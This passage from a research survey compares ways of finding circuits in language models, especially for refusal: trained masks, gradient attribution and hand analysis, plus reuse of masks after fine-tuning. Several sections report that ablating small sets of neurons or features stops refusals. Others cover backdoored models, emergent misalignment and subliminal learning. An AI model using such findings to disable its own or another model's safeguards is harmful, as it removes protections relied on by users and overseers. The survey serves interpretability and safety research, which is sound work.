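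Yu, Huang and colleagues then ran each circuit alone on 50 harmful prompts from another dataset and counted only explicit refusals, so nonsense output did not count. All three circuits refused every prompt. But the full models had refused only about 48, 35 and 16 per cent of these prompts, so the circuits do not reproduce the models' behaviour. A circuit that refuses every input would get the same score, and this team did not test harmless prompts either.

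Several independent training runs on the same version of Llama gave circuits that shared 26 per cent of their neurons on average. This is well above the under 1 per cent expected for random sets of this size, but much lower than the 50 to 70 per cent overlap between Edge Pruning runs on simpler tasks. Yu, Huang and colleagues conclude that a model has many circuits capable of refusal.

They also trained for only 50 updates, then kept the neurons with the highest trained values instead of rounding each gate at the cut-off used in training. A longer run might settle on a more consistent set. Such a short run may also resemble a ranking by attribution scores, given the link Arora and colleagues proved between the two.

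### Fine-tuning only the circuit

Both teams used their masks to limit which parts of a model fine-tuning could change. Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests or perform worse at other tasks, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal. If refusal depends on a small set of components, changing only those components during safety training, or protecting them during ordinary fine-tuning, might avoid some of this damage. Kasliwal and colleagues restricted edits to high-scoring channels for the same reason.

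SafeSeek removed the planted refusal from Llama by fine-tuning only the backdoor circuit on clean examples. Attack success fell from 100 to 0 per cent while 98 per cent of the parameters stayed fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced attack success to 0 per cent, so the mask reduced the number of parameters to train but did not lower attack success any further.

They then fine-tuned Llama to be more helpful and measured how often it still responded harmlessly to harmful prompts. The rate fell from 94.5 to 89.8 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 93.8 per cent with the mask. It is unclear what the mask did in this test, because according to the method section fine-tuning changes only the circuit, while according to the abstract it leaves the circuit out. They also did not test fine-tuning on an equally small random set of parameters, which might have preserved refusal too because less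 of the model could change.

*SafeEvo* includes that comparison. The researchers trained each model on examples of refusals in three ways: letting any neuron change, changing only the circuit's neurons, and changing only an equal number of random neurons. They measured attack success on HarmBench and refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest.

| Model | Attack success, unrestricted | Attack success, random | Attack success, circuit | Harmless refused, unrestricted | Harmless refused, random | Harmless refused, circuit |
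|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.0% | 18.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen | 0.6% | 20.8% | 6.9% | 28.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| Mistral | 0.6% | 9.4% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |

Changing the circuit reduced harmful answers more than changing random neurons did. This was also true when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with four random seeds. Average attack success for Llama was 5.5 per cent with the circuit and 20.3 per cent with random neurons, compared with 11.3 and 19.8 for Qwen and 5.4 and 12.6 for Mistral. But the researchers reused the same mask each time, so they didn't test whether another of the many possible circuits would work as well.

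The drop in needless refusals seems to come mainly from changing few neurons, since changing random neurons reduced them almost as much. When the researchers instead trained Qwen on pairs of better and worse answers, attack success was 0 per cent whether they restricted training to the circuit or to random neurons, but the circuit version refused 17.6 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0 per cent for the random version.

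The circuit versions made fewer needless refusals but also gave more harmful answers. XSTest includes harmful prompts worded to resemble its harmless ones. After training on refusals, the circuit version of Llama gave harmful answers to 62.0 per cent of these, compared with 50.5 per cent for the unrestricted version. The difference was in the same direction for Qwen and Mistral.

The team also tried a method that chooses neurons by their activity on harmful prompts and fine-tunes only those. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama to 0 per cent, but the model then refused 86.4 per cent of harmless prompts. Fine-tuning only a small number of neurons therefore does not necessarily prevent needless refusals.

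### Is refusal one behaviour?

Training a mask on refusal assumes that everything in the training set is one behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 11 categories of refusal and similar responses. Some involved harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others involved questions too incomplete to answer, tasks the model can't perform, and questions that treat the model as a person.

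For each category, the researchers calculated a refusal direction from the difference between the model's average activations on that category's prompts and on harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. When they recalculated a direction from other prompts in the same category, the similarity was usually above 0.95, so the differences between categories are real. Yet steering the model along any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, one direction produced warnings about illegality, and another produced reminders that the model has no body.

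To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. In each of three layers, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered prompts in each of 11 categories. About 880 features appeared on all 11 lists, and only about 1,200 appeared on at least one. They describe a shared core of refusal features and a long tail of features that belong to one or a few categories.

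The core may be smaller than it appears from these figures. Most of the categories were compared with the same pool of harmless prompts, so features that are unusual in that pool would appear on many lists. A list of 1,000 features is also very long for a measurement at a single token. In a sparse autoencoder from the same collection, which Khindkar and Povarova (2026) used in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, only about 91 features are active at a time. Some of the shared features may therefore hardly ever activate and rank about the same in every category.

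Khindkar and Povarova found that two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B can be weakened separately. Before ablation, the model refused every harmful request and every question about its own instructions, such as its system prompt. Ablating 250 features linked to harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55 per cent, but the model still refused every question about its instructions. Ablating 250 features linked to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent.

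Each of these figures comes from only 10 to 20 prompts. On questions about the model, the ablation mostly changed how the model declined. A language model judged half of the responses after ablation to be evasions and only a tenth to be neither refusals nor evasions.

Harmful requests also fall into groups. Eswar and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the rows selected for hate and for crime overlapped by 44.5 per cent, and those for medical and for legal advice by 28.7 per cent. The overlap between these two groups was at most 13 per cent. The same scoring method produced all of these selections, so the method alone can't explain the difference.

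The training prompts help determine which circuit a mask finds. Joad and colleagues compared directions calculated from a single category with one calculated from a mixture of all 11. In Llama-3-8B, ablating a single-category direction stopped between 14 and 39 per cent of refusals across the whole collection, while ablating the mixed direction stopped 70 per cent. The mixed direction also used different harmless prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

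A mask trained on one category of request could include components specific to that category and miss others that are important for other categories. To find components shared across categories, a researcher would need prompts from many categories and separate results for each, plus several masks per category to show how much masks differ between runs on the same category. The SafeSeek masks were trained on one dataset of harmful requests and worked fairly well on AgentHarm, but this does not show whether they include the components that handle incomplete questions or impossible tasks.

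### Why estimates of size differ so much

SafeSeek stopped most refusals by removing less than 1 per cent of neurons and about 3 per cent of heads. Siu and colleagues needed 28 to 48 per cent of a model's components to preserve the effect of steering. Both results can be right because the two teams counted different units and ran different tests.

Siu and colleagues counted whole attention and MLP blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP block has more than 14,000 neurons. If the 0.79 per cent of neurons that SafeSeek removed were spread evenly, every MLP block would contain more than 100 of them, and a count of whole blocks would include 100 per cent of the MLP blocks.

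Stopping a behaviour can also take far fewer components than preserving it. Suppose ten blocks each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total is at least 9. Ablating any two blocks lowers the total to 8 and stops the refusal, but at least nine must stay on to keep it. A researcher would therefore report 20 per cent of the blocks when looking for the smallest set to remove, but 90 per cent when looking for the smallest set to keep.

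Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, found similar differences within one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using attribution scores on connections. They split the model at a middle layer, where they measured the refusal direction. Before that layer, 699 of 260,956 connections (0.27 per cent) were enough to restore the signal along the direction after they had removed it, with a faithfulness of 0.99. After that layer, they needed 8,000 of 194,117 connections (4.1 per cent) to carry the effect of steering through to the written answer, with a faithfulness of 0.87. A single connected circuit from the input to the first word of the answer needed 21,605 connections to reach a similar score.

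The result also depends on the values given to the parts of the model outside the circuit. In SafeSeek, every component outside the circuit outputs zero, so the circuit has to produce readable text by itself. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu instead give the connections outside the circuit the values from a run with only the refusal direction removed. The rest of the model can still handle grammar and the subject of the request, so the circuit only has to supply the refusal. In one such test, keeping the original values on 3,000 connections gave a refusal rate of 95.3 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent in the unmodified model and 6.3 per cent with the direction removed.

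Some behaviours may also need larger circuits than others. The same researchers studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They found that 2,998 connections were enough to carry the effect of steering, with a faithfulness of 0.92. But tracing the sycophancy signal in the prompt back to the input took 16,451 connections, and they found no small connected circuit that both scored well and strongly changed the answers.

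## Cost and accuracy against hand analysis and gradient scores

Most direct comparisons between trained masks and other methods use simpler behaviours than refusal. The most common is name completion in GPT-2 small, because researchers had already worked out a circuit for it by hand.

### The hand-made standard

In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of these classes: name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong one (the S stands for the subject, John).

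A trained mask could leave the same 26 heads on, but it would not show which of them promote "Mary" and which suppress "John". Researchers would need further experiments to learn what each head does.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by combining several kinds of causal intervention, and described their work as the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness (whether it leaves out anything important) and minimality (whether it contains anything unnecessary). The tests supported their explanation but revealed gaps in it. The circuit covers only attention heads, so it does not show what the MLP blocks contribute.

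The main cost is researchers' time, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives as the reason for automating the search.

### What the cost depends on

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which automates the patching experiments. ACDC starts at the model's output and works back towards the input, testing each connection in turn and permanently removing it if the output changes by less than a threshold. The number of tests therefore grows with the number of connections.

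Edge attribution patching estimates the results of all these tests at once. It scores each connection using the activations from the sending component and the gradient from the receiving one. Each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections the model has. Integrated gradients needs more passes because it averages over several points between the two inputs. Mueller and colleagues use five points and compare two versions. The first interpolates only the model's input between the two prompts and computes the activations from it, so it needs about five times as many passes as edge attribution patching. The second interpolates the activations, one layer at a time, so it needs about 5 × 12 = 60 passes for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

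The time needed to train a mask depends mainly on the number of training steps. Bhaskar and colleagues measured all three approaches on one H100 processor, using name-completion prompts built from 30 sentence templates. Each circuit kept about 3.4 per cent of the connections. The table gives the time taken, with the KL divergence from the full model in brackets (lower is better).

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
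|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours (0.92) | 11.3 hours (0.88) | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 21 seconds (3.47) | 43 seconds (3.66) | 3.4 hours (3.78) |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes (0.25) | 49 minutes (0.22) | 51 minutes (0.20) |

At this size, only the trained mask had a divergence below 0.69, which is what choosing between the two names at random would give. With 200 examples, training the mask took about 130 times as long as attribution patching and a seventh as long as ACDC.

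Edge Pruning was the fastest method on 100,000 examples because its 3,000 training steps take the same time regardless of dataset size. This advantage has little practical value over attribution patching, whose circuits got slightly worse with more data, so a researcher could run attribution patching on only 200 examples in 21 seconds. More data slightly improved Edge Pruning's mask, and Bhaskar and colleagues recommend their method for varied tasks that need many examples to define them. Refusal may be such a task, because many kinds of request can trigger it.

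The differences grow with the size of the model. CodeLlama-13B has about 3.87 million connections, roughly 120 times as many as GPT-2 small. ACDC would need about 26 days for 200 examples even if each test ran as fast as in GPT-2 small, and a model with 13 billion parameters takes far longer to run. Edge Pruning took around 35 hours per mask on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 1,100 GPU hours, and used 600 gigabytes of system memory. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report how much GPU memory each method used, but they acknowledge that their method may need more than attribution patching.

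### Edge Pruning's accuracy in 2024

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks in GPT-2 small. On name completion with 30 templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as ACDC's with 1.2 per cent of the connections instead of 3.2 per cent. It also did clearly better on predicting a plausible end year for a war. On two simpler tasks, name completion with a single template and choosing "he" or "she", the methods were about equally faithful unless the circuits were very small. The researchers suggest that testing connections separately works well enough on such simple tasks.

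The 2024 comparison used only the basic form of attribution patching, without integrated gradients, so it does not show that masks beat gradient scores in general.

Two further tests used transformers whose true circuits were known because a tool called Tracr had compiled them from short programs. One program calculates the fraction of x's in a list so far, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. But *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that ACDC also fully recovers the circuits of toy models when it uses zero ablation, so these tests show that masks can find a clearly defined circuit, but don't show that they do so better than ACDC.

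Bhaskar and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". They trained one mask on prompts that gave an instruction and another on prompts that gave three worked examples.

| Model | Connections | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
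| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit kept at most 0.04 per cent of the connections, and its accuracy on its own kind of prompt was within 3 percentage points of the full model's. The circuits matched the full model less closely than these accuracies suggest, because each gave a different answer on about a tenth of the prompts. Each must therefore have avoided some of the full model's mistakes and made others.

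A circuit with more than 1,000 connections is also hard to understand. The researchers examined one small region by hand and found two heads that work together. One attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and the other attends from the second value back to the operator and reads the first head's result. The researchers suggested that this pair computes the value of the expression, but they had not tested this with interventions. The mask had reduced the search from millions of connections to about a thousand, but most of those were still unexplained.

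### Do masks find the heads that people found?

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Edge Pruning recovers the components in hand-made circuits. Those circuits list components rather than connections, so they counted a component as found if the mask kept any connection to or from it. Edge Pruning overlapped slightly more than ACDC with the hand-made circuit for name completion and slightly less with the one for end years.

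Overlap with a hand-made circuit should not be the main test of accuracy. Hand analysis usually ablates one component at a time, so the hand-made circuit may miss components that matter only in combination.

In 2026, Seth and colleagues ran six methods on name completion in GPT-2 small, scoring whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They compared each method's 15 top-scoring components with 15 heads from the circuit found by hand. A random choice of 15 of the 156 components would include between one and two of those heads on average. The table leaves out one variant of attribution patching, and its times include the time spent testing the circuit.

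| Method | Hand-found heads among top 15 | Faithfulness, counterfactual ablation | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 s |
| With integrated gradients | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 s |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit (trained mask) | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 s |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 s |

The trained mask took no longer than attribution patching here. Masking whole components takes only 156 gates, compared with tens of thousands for masking connections, so most of Edge Pruning's extra compute time probably comes from masking connections. But the mask was less accurate, recovering five of the heads found by hand, while attribution patching recovered nine.

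Contextual decomposition, which splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts, found none of the heads identified by hand but still scored well on faithfulness. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLP blocks, which the hand-made circuit does not cover. Low overlap can therefore mean that a method selected components the original researchers did not examine.

Seth and colleagues ran each method with one random seed and do not claim a general ranking. They also attribute part of ACDC's poor result to their procedure, which fixes the same circuit size for every method, whereas ACDC normally determines the size itself.

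### Scoring circuits of every size

A method may do well at one circuit size and badly at another, so Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. Its integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better, and its integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best.

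Suppose two methods give these faithfulness scores, with fewer sizes than in the benchmark to keep the sums short:

| Share kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The area is the sum, over each pair of neighbouring sizes, of the average of the two scores times the gap between the sizes. For method A, CPR is 0.4 × 0.1 + 1.1 × 0.1 + 1.3 × 0.3 + 1.1 × 0.5 = 1.09. CMD uses the same calculation on the distances from 1, which are 1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so it is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.23. Method B has a CPR of 0.91 and a CMD of 0.09.

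Method A is better at finding components that promote the behaviour, and method B is better at finding circuits that behave like the full model. A mask trained to match the full model should resemble method B, with a CPR near 1 and a CMD near 0.

Both scores give little weight to small circuits because they measure area, and small circuits cover only a narrow range of sizes. Raising faithfulness from 0 to 1 at every size up to 1 per cent would add less than 0.02 to CPR. Edge Pruning is designed to find circuits in this range, which are the only ones a person could hope to study in detail.

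### Masks and gradient scores on the benchmark

The benchmark's trained mask uses Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling. After training, Mueller and colleagues rank the connections by their estimated probability of belonging to the circuit, so one mask gives circuits of every size. They could run the method on only three of the benchmark's 11 combinations of model and task because of the memory it needs.

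The table includes another test on a small transformer trained to complete names through a known circuit. This test's score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The tasks are name completion in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and multiple-choice questions about colours in Qwen.

| Method | Known circuit | CMD: GPT-2 names | CMD: Qwen names | CMD: Qwen choices | CPR: GPT-2 names | CPR: Qwen names | CPR: Qwen choices |
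|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
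| Trained mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

On name completion, the circuit found by the mask matched the full model about as closely as those found by the best gradient scores. It did worse on the multiple-choice questions, with a circuit-model distance (CMD) of 0.20 compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the gradient methods. On the known circuit, the mask did only slightly better than basic attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients over inputs is the best method overall, but that masks and the other attribution methods are still competitive.

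Exact patching did worse than guessing on the known circuit, although attribution patching is only an approximation of exact patching. Exact patching was so slow that the team had to use fewer examples, which may partly explain the result. It also tests connections separately, whereas training a mask adjusts them together, but Mueller and colleagues note that mask training still did not perform best.

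These results seem to conflict with the 2024 comparison, where Edge Pruning had a far lower KL divergence than attribution patching on name completion in GPT-2 small. In the benchmark, a different trained mask and attribution patching have the same CMD on that task. This may be because the benchmark averages over large circuits, or because it scores only the difference between two logits, while KL divergence covers every possible next token.

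For example, suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while a circuit gives them 0.09 and 0.01 and spreads the rest over unrelated words. The difference between the two names' logits is the same, so the circuit's faithfulness is a perfect 1. But the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, because the circuit would usually write something else. The 2024 results therefore matter more than the benchmark's ranking suggests for a researcher who needs a small circuit that can produce the behaviour.

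### Combining a mask with gradient scores

In a competition based on the benchmark, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used gradient scores to initialise a mask. They computed integrated-gradients scores, ranked the connections within each layer by the size of their scores, and converted the ranks into starting values for Edge Pruning's gates. They then trained the mask for 1,000 steps, a third as many as in the original GPT-2 experiments.

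A gate's value measures how important a connection is, but not whether it helps or hinders the behaviour. The result also required the sign of each connection's effect, because circuits score higher on CPR when they leave out connections that hinder the behaviour. Mondorf and colleagues took the sign either from the original gradient score or from the gradient with respect to the trained gate.

On the competition's hidden test data, the method had an average CPR of 1.75, compared with 1.59 for integrated gradients. Averaging the mask's scores with those of three attribution methods raised CPR to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. Averaging the three attribution methods without the mask gave 1.59, the same as integrated gradients alone, so the mask evidently improved the combined score.

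The evidence covers only the three model-task combinations that the benchmark's mask could also handle. The team tuned its settings to maximise CPR and minimise CMD on separate validation data. It did not report results for a mask trained from an ordinary starting point, so it is unclear how much the gradient scores helped.

### Gradient scores that allow for interactions

One argument for masks is that attribution scores treat components as independent. Edin, Christensen and colleagues reduced this weakness without training anything in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025).

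An attention head can read the same information from two positions. Suppose it gives half its attention to each of two positions that hold the value 1, and none to a third that holds 0. Its output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions moves the attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. It changes to 0 only if both are removed. For the same reason, the gradient for each position is close to zero, so attribution patching would rate both as unimportant.

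Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), leaves the forward run unchanged but alters the backward pass in three ways:

- It spreads the attention more evenly when computing gradients. Positions with different values then enter the calculation, and the gradients no longer cancel out.
- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as fixed. Otherwise, removing one component makes the model amplify the others, which hides part of the effect.
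- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces 12 and 15, their product is 180, but multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gives 360.

GIM takes about as much compute as basic attribution patching. Its CPR averaged 2.13 over all 11 combinations in the benchmark, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients. On the Qwen multiple-choice questions, it scored 2.47, compared with 1.22 for Mondorf and colleagues' combined method and 1.17 for the benchmark's trained mask.

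On CMD, GIM scored about the same as integrated gradients. It is therefore much better at finding components that promote a behaviour, but only about as good at finding circuits that behave like the full model. Edin and colleagues object that, when computing CMD, the benchmark builds circuits from the connections with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. A method that correctly identifies harmful connections therefore includes them in its circuit and may score worse as a result.

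The correction for attention also assumes that all interacting positions change together, which Edin and colleagues admit may be false for some inputs. Like other attribution scores, GIM misses backup components that are inactive on both prompts.

RelP takes a similar approach. During the backward pass, it replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current prompt. It also holds the attention pattern fixed, so unlike GIM, it ignores any effect a component has by changing where a head attends. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied RelP to neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. RelP needed one backward pass per example, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

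They also tested RelP on the benchmark's five Llama tasks and called it the best attribution method. Its average CMD was 0.08, the same as basic attribution patching and slightly better than integrated gradients over inputs, which averaged 0.10. They did not include a trained mask in the comparison.

On current evidence, gradient scores are the better first choice for ranking connections in a large model. The newer ones need little more compute than the basic version, and they run on models where training a mask over connections takes dozens of processors. The evidence for masks is strongest for very small circuits, but none of these papers compares Edge Pruning with GIM or RelP by KL divergence at that size.

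### What this means for refusal

The benchmark does not include refusal, and none of the refusal studies described so far applies hand analysis, gradient scores and mask training to the same model and prompts.

*SafeEvo* comes closest to a comparison, with a fine-tuning test. Training only the mask's neurons caused far fewer needless refusals than training neurons chosen by their activity, but let more attacks succeed. However, activity is a crude score that does not use gradients, and the test measures the results of fine-tuning, not how well either method located refusal in the original model.

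The ranking on name completion may not hold for refusal. Mask training can find inactive backup features, like those Prakash and colleagues discovered, that gradient scores miss. Some masks also need no counterfactual inputs. IBCircuit, for example, trains only on the original prompts, so it avoids having to match harmful and harmless requests token for token. But the benchmark's mask did worst on the multiple-choice task, and writing a refusal is even less like completing a name than answering a multiple-choice question is.

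Gradient scores would also take much less compute. SafeSeek trained on 100 examples for 100 epochs, which takes at least 10,000 forward and backward passes. Attribution patching on 100 pairs of prompts takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes. Researchers could test whether the extra training is worthwhile by running both methods on the same chat model, prompts and type of component, then comparing circuits of equal size. They would need to count written refusals on both harmful and harmless requests.

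## Reusing a mask on a later version of the same model

A mask that still worked on the next version of a model would save the cost of training another.

### Four kinds of reuse

A researcher with a mask for one model could reuse that work on another model in four ways:

- Copy the mask, applying the old gates to the new model without further training.
- Translate the mask, using a function trained to convert one model's circuit into a circuit for the other. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) is an example of this approach.
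- Use a trained mask-maker, a separate network that examines a new model and outputs gates for it. De Cao and colleagues' DiffMask does this for new inputs, but it reads the activations of one particular model.
- Run the recipe again, training a new mask with the same prompts, loss and settings.

Copying the mask to a later version of the model requires no new training. Training a new mask with the same recipe takes as much computation as training the original, although it can avoid a new search for good settings.

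Copying a mask requires each component of the old model to have exactly one counterpart in the new one. A fine-tuned model meets this condition because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and adjusts them, so the third head in layer ten is still the same head with slightly different weights. A model trained again from random weights does not meet it, even with the same number of layers and heads, because nothing makes the third head in layer ten learn the same job again. Users often can't tell from a version number whether the developer fine-tuned the old model or retrained it from scratch.

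*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) relied on this correspondence to find neurons involved in safety. The researchers compared each neuron's activation in models with and without safety training, then selected the neurons that differed most and copied their activations from the safety-trained model into the other. Copying the activations of about 5 per cent of the neurons restored more than 90 per cent of the safety performance. This could work only because the model without safety training could still use the copied activations.

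The correspondence settles where each gate goes on the new model. Whether the right gates are open depends on how much fine-tuning changed.

### What fine-tuning keeps

Early results suggested that fine-tuning changes a model's circuits little. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds the key. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this than the original model. The researchers found the original model's circuit for entity tracking and ran the same circuit in the fine-tuned models, where it did better than the whole original model. They attributed most of the improvement to better use of information about the correct entity's position. The old circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the fine-tuned models' ability it accounts for.

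According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Jain and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning made a small change on top of the models' existing abilities.

A model changes more during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) followed models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through this stage. The algorithm a model used for a task stayed the same, but different heads could take over its steps. A mask listing the heads would then be out of date, even though an explanation of the algorithm would still be correct.

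*H-Neurons* (2025) identified individual neurons in chat models whose activity predicts hallucination (stating false things as fact). The same neurons predicted it in the base models, and fine-tuning had changed their weights less than those of the average neuron. This tested transfer from a chat model back to the earlier base model, whereas reusing a mask after an update involves transfer to a later model.

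In November 2026, Anthropic published a case study on the same question. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, start from the fact that an MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models had one of three planted behaviours:

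- a backdoor
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs

Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. They also use the comparison to build methods that find a hidden behaviour from the weights alone.

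Even if every neuron keeps its function in the new version, so that each gate still controls the same thing, a behaviour can come to depend on different neurons. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) describes a similar change in attention heads. It compares how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model with the same architecture, classify commands in PowerShell, a scripting language. Both models used the same broad route, from a detector in the early layers to a decision in the late ones, but different late heads mattered most. A mask that kept only the most important late heads of one model would therefore fit the other badly.

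*DLM-Scope* (2026) also found a problem in late layers when it studied a diffusion language model (one that fills in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right). Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model worked well on its chat version at five of the six depths tested, but less well at the deepest. This may matter for refusal, because Herring and colleagues found the neurons that best separate harmful from benign prompts mostly in the last layers.

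### Moving a circuit between a base model and its chat version

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, moved circuits between two versions of a model and measured how well they worked. They studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 estimation questions, which had nine possible answers each. The sentence contained either a low or a high number, such as 15 or 49 for a question whose answer was 27 days. A control prompt had a string of X's in place of the number.

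They measured the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that matched the irrelevant number. They scored connections with integrated gradients instead of training masks. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the control prompt, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced all other activations with those from the prompt containing the irrelevant number.

The tests covered the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. When each circuit contained the top 5 per cent of connections, the base and chat versions shared 64 to 66 per cent of them. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66 to 71 per cent. By this measure, chat training changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high numbers did.

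The circuits' faithfulness varied much more. The table shows the results at the same circuit size. Random sets of connections scored about 0 in every case.

| Model tested | Irrelevant number | Its own circuit | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, chat | Low | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Llama, base | Low | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Llama, chat | Low | 0.41 | 0.17 |
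| Qwen, base | High | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, chat | High | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | High | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama, chat | High | 0.86 | 0.57 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the borrowed circuit's score was further from 1 than that of the model's own circuit. These seven include all four cases where a circuit from the base model was used in the chat version, which is the direction that matters for an update. Every borrowed circuit still did better than random connections.

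Circuits of up to 5 per cent make up only a twentieth of the area under the faithfulness curve, which averages over all circuit sizes. Owusu and colleagues also counted any score above 1 as 1, so the 1.86 in the table looks like a perfect result in the average. By this measure, the transfer looks almost perfect, with borrowed circuits scoring 0.90 to 0.99, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 for a model's own circuits and 0.25 to 0.33 for random ones.

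They conclude that chat training keeps the broad pathway but changes which connections matter most. This would explain why small circuits transfer less well. For example, if a connection ranks 4 per cent from the top in the base model and 8 per cent from the top in the chat version, a circuit of the top 10 per cent of connections includes it in both models, but a circuit of the top 5 per cent includes it only in the base model.

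Some of the variation probably does not come from chat training. The chat version of Llama scored only 0.41 with its own circuit for low numbers, compared with 0.81 with its own circuit for high numbers, so the low-number circuit was poor to begin with. In the base version of Llama, low numbers changed the logit difference by only 0.12. Faithfulness divides by that change, so an error of 0.05 in the logits would move the score by about 0.4. Qwen's fall from 0.92 to 0.29 is harder to explain this way, because low numbers changed its logit difference by 1.28.

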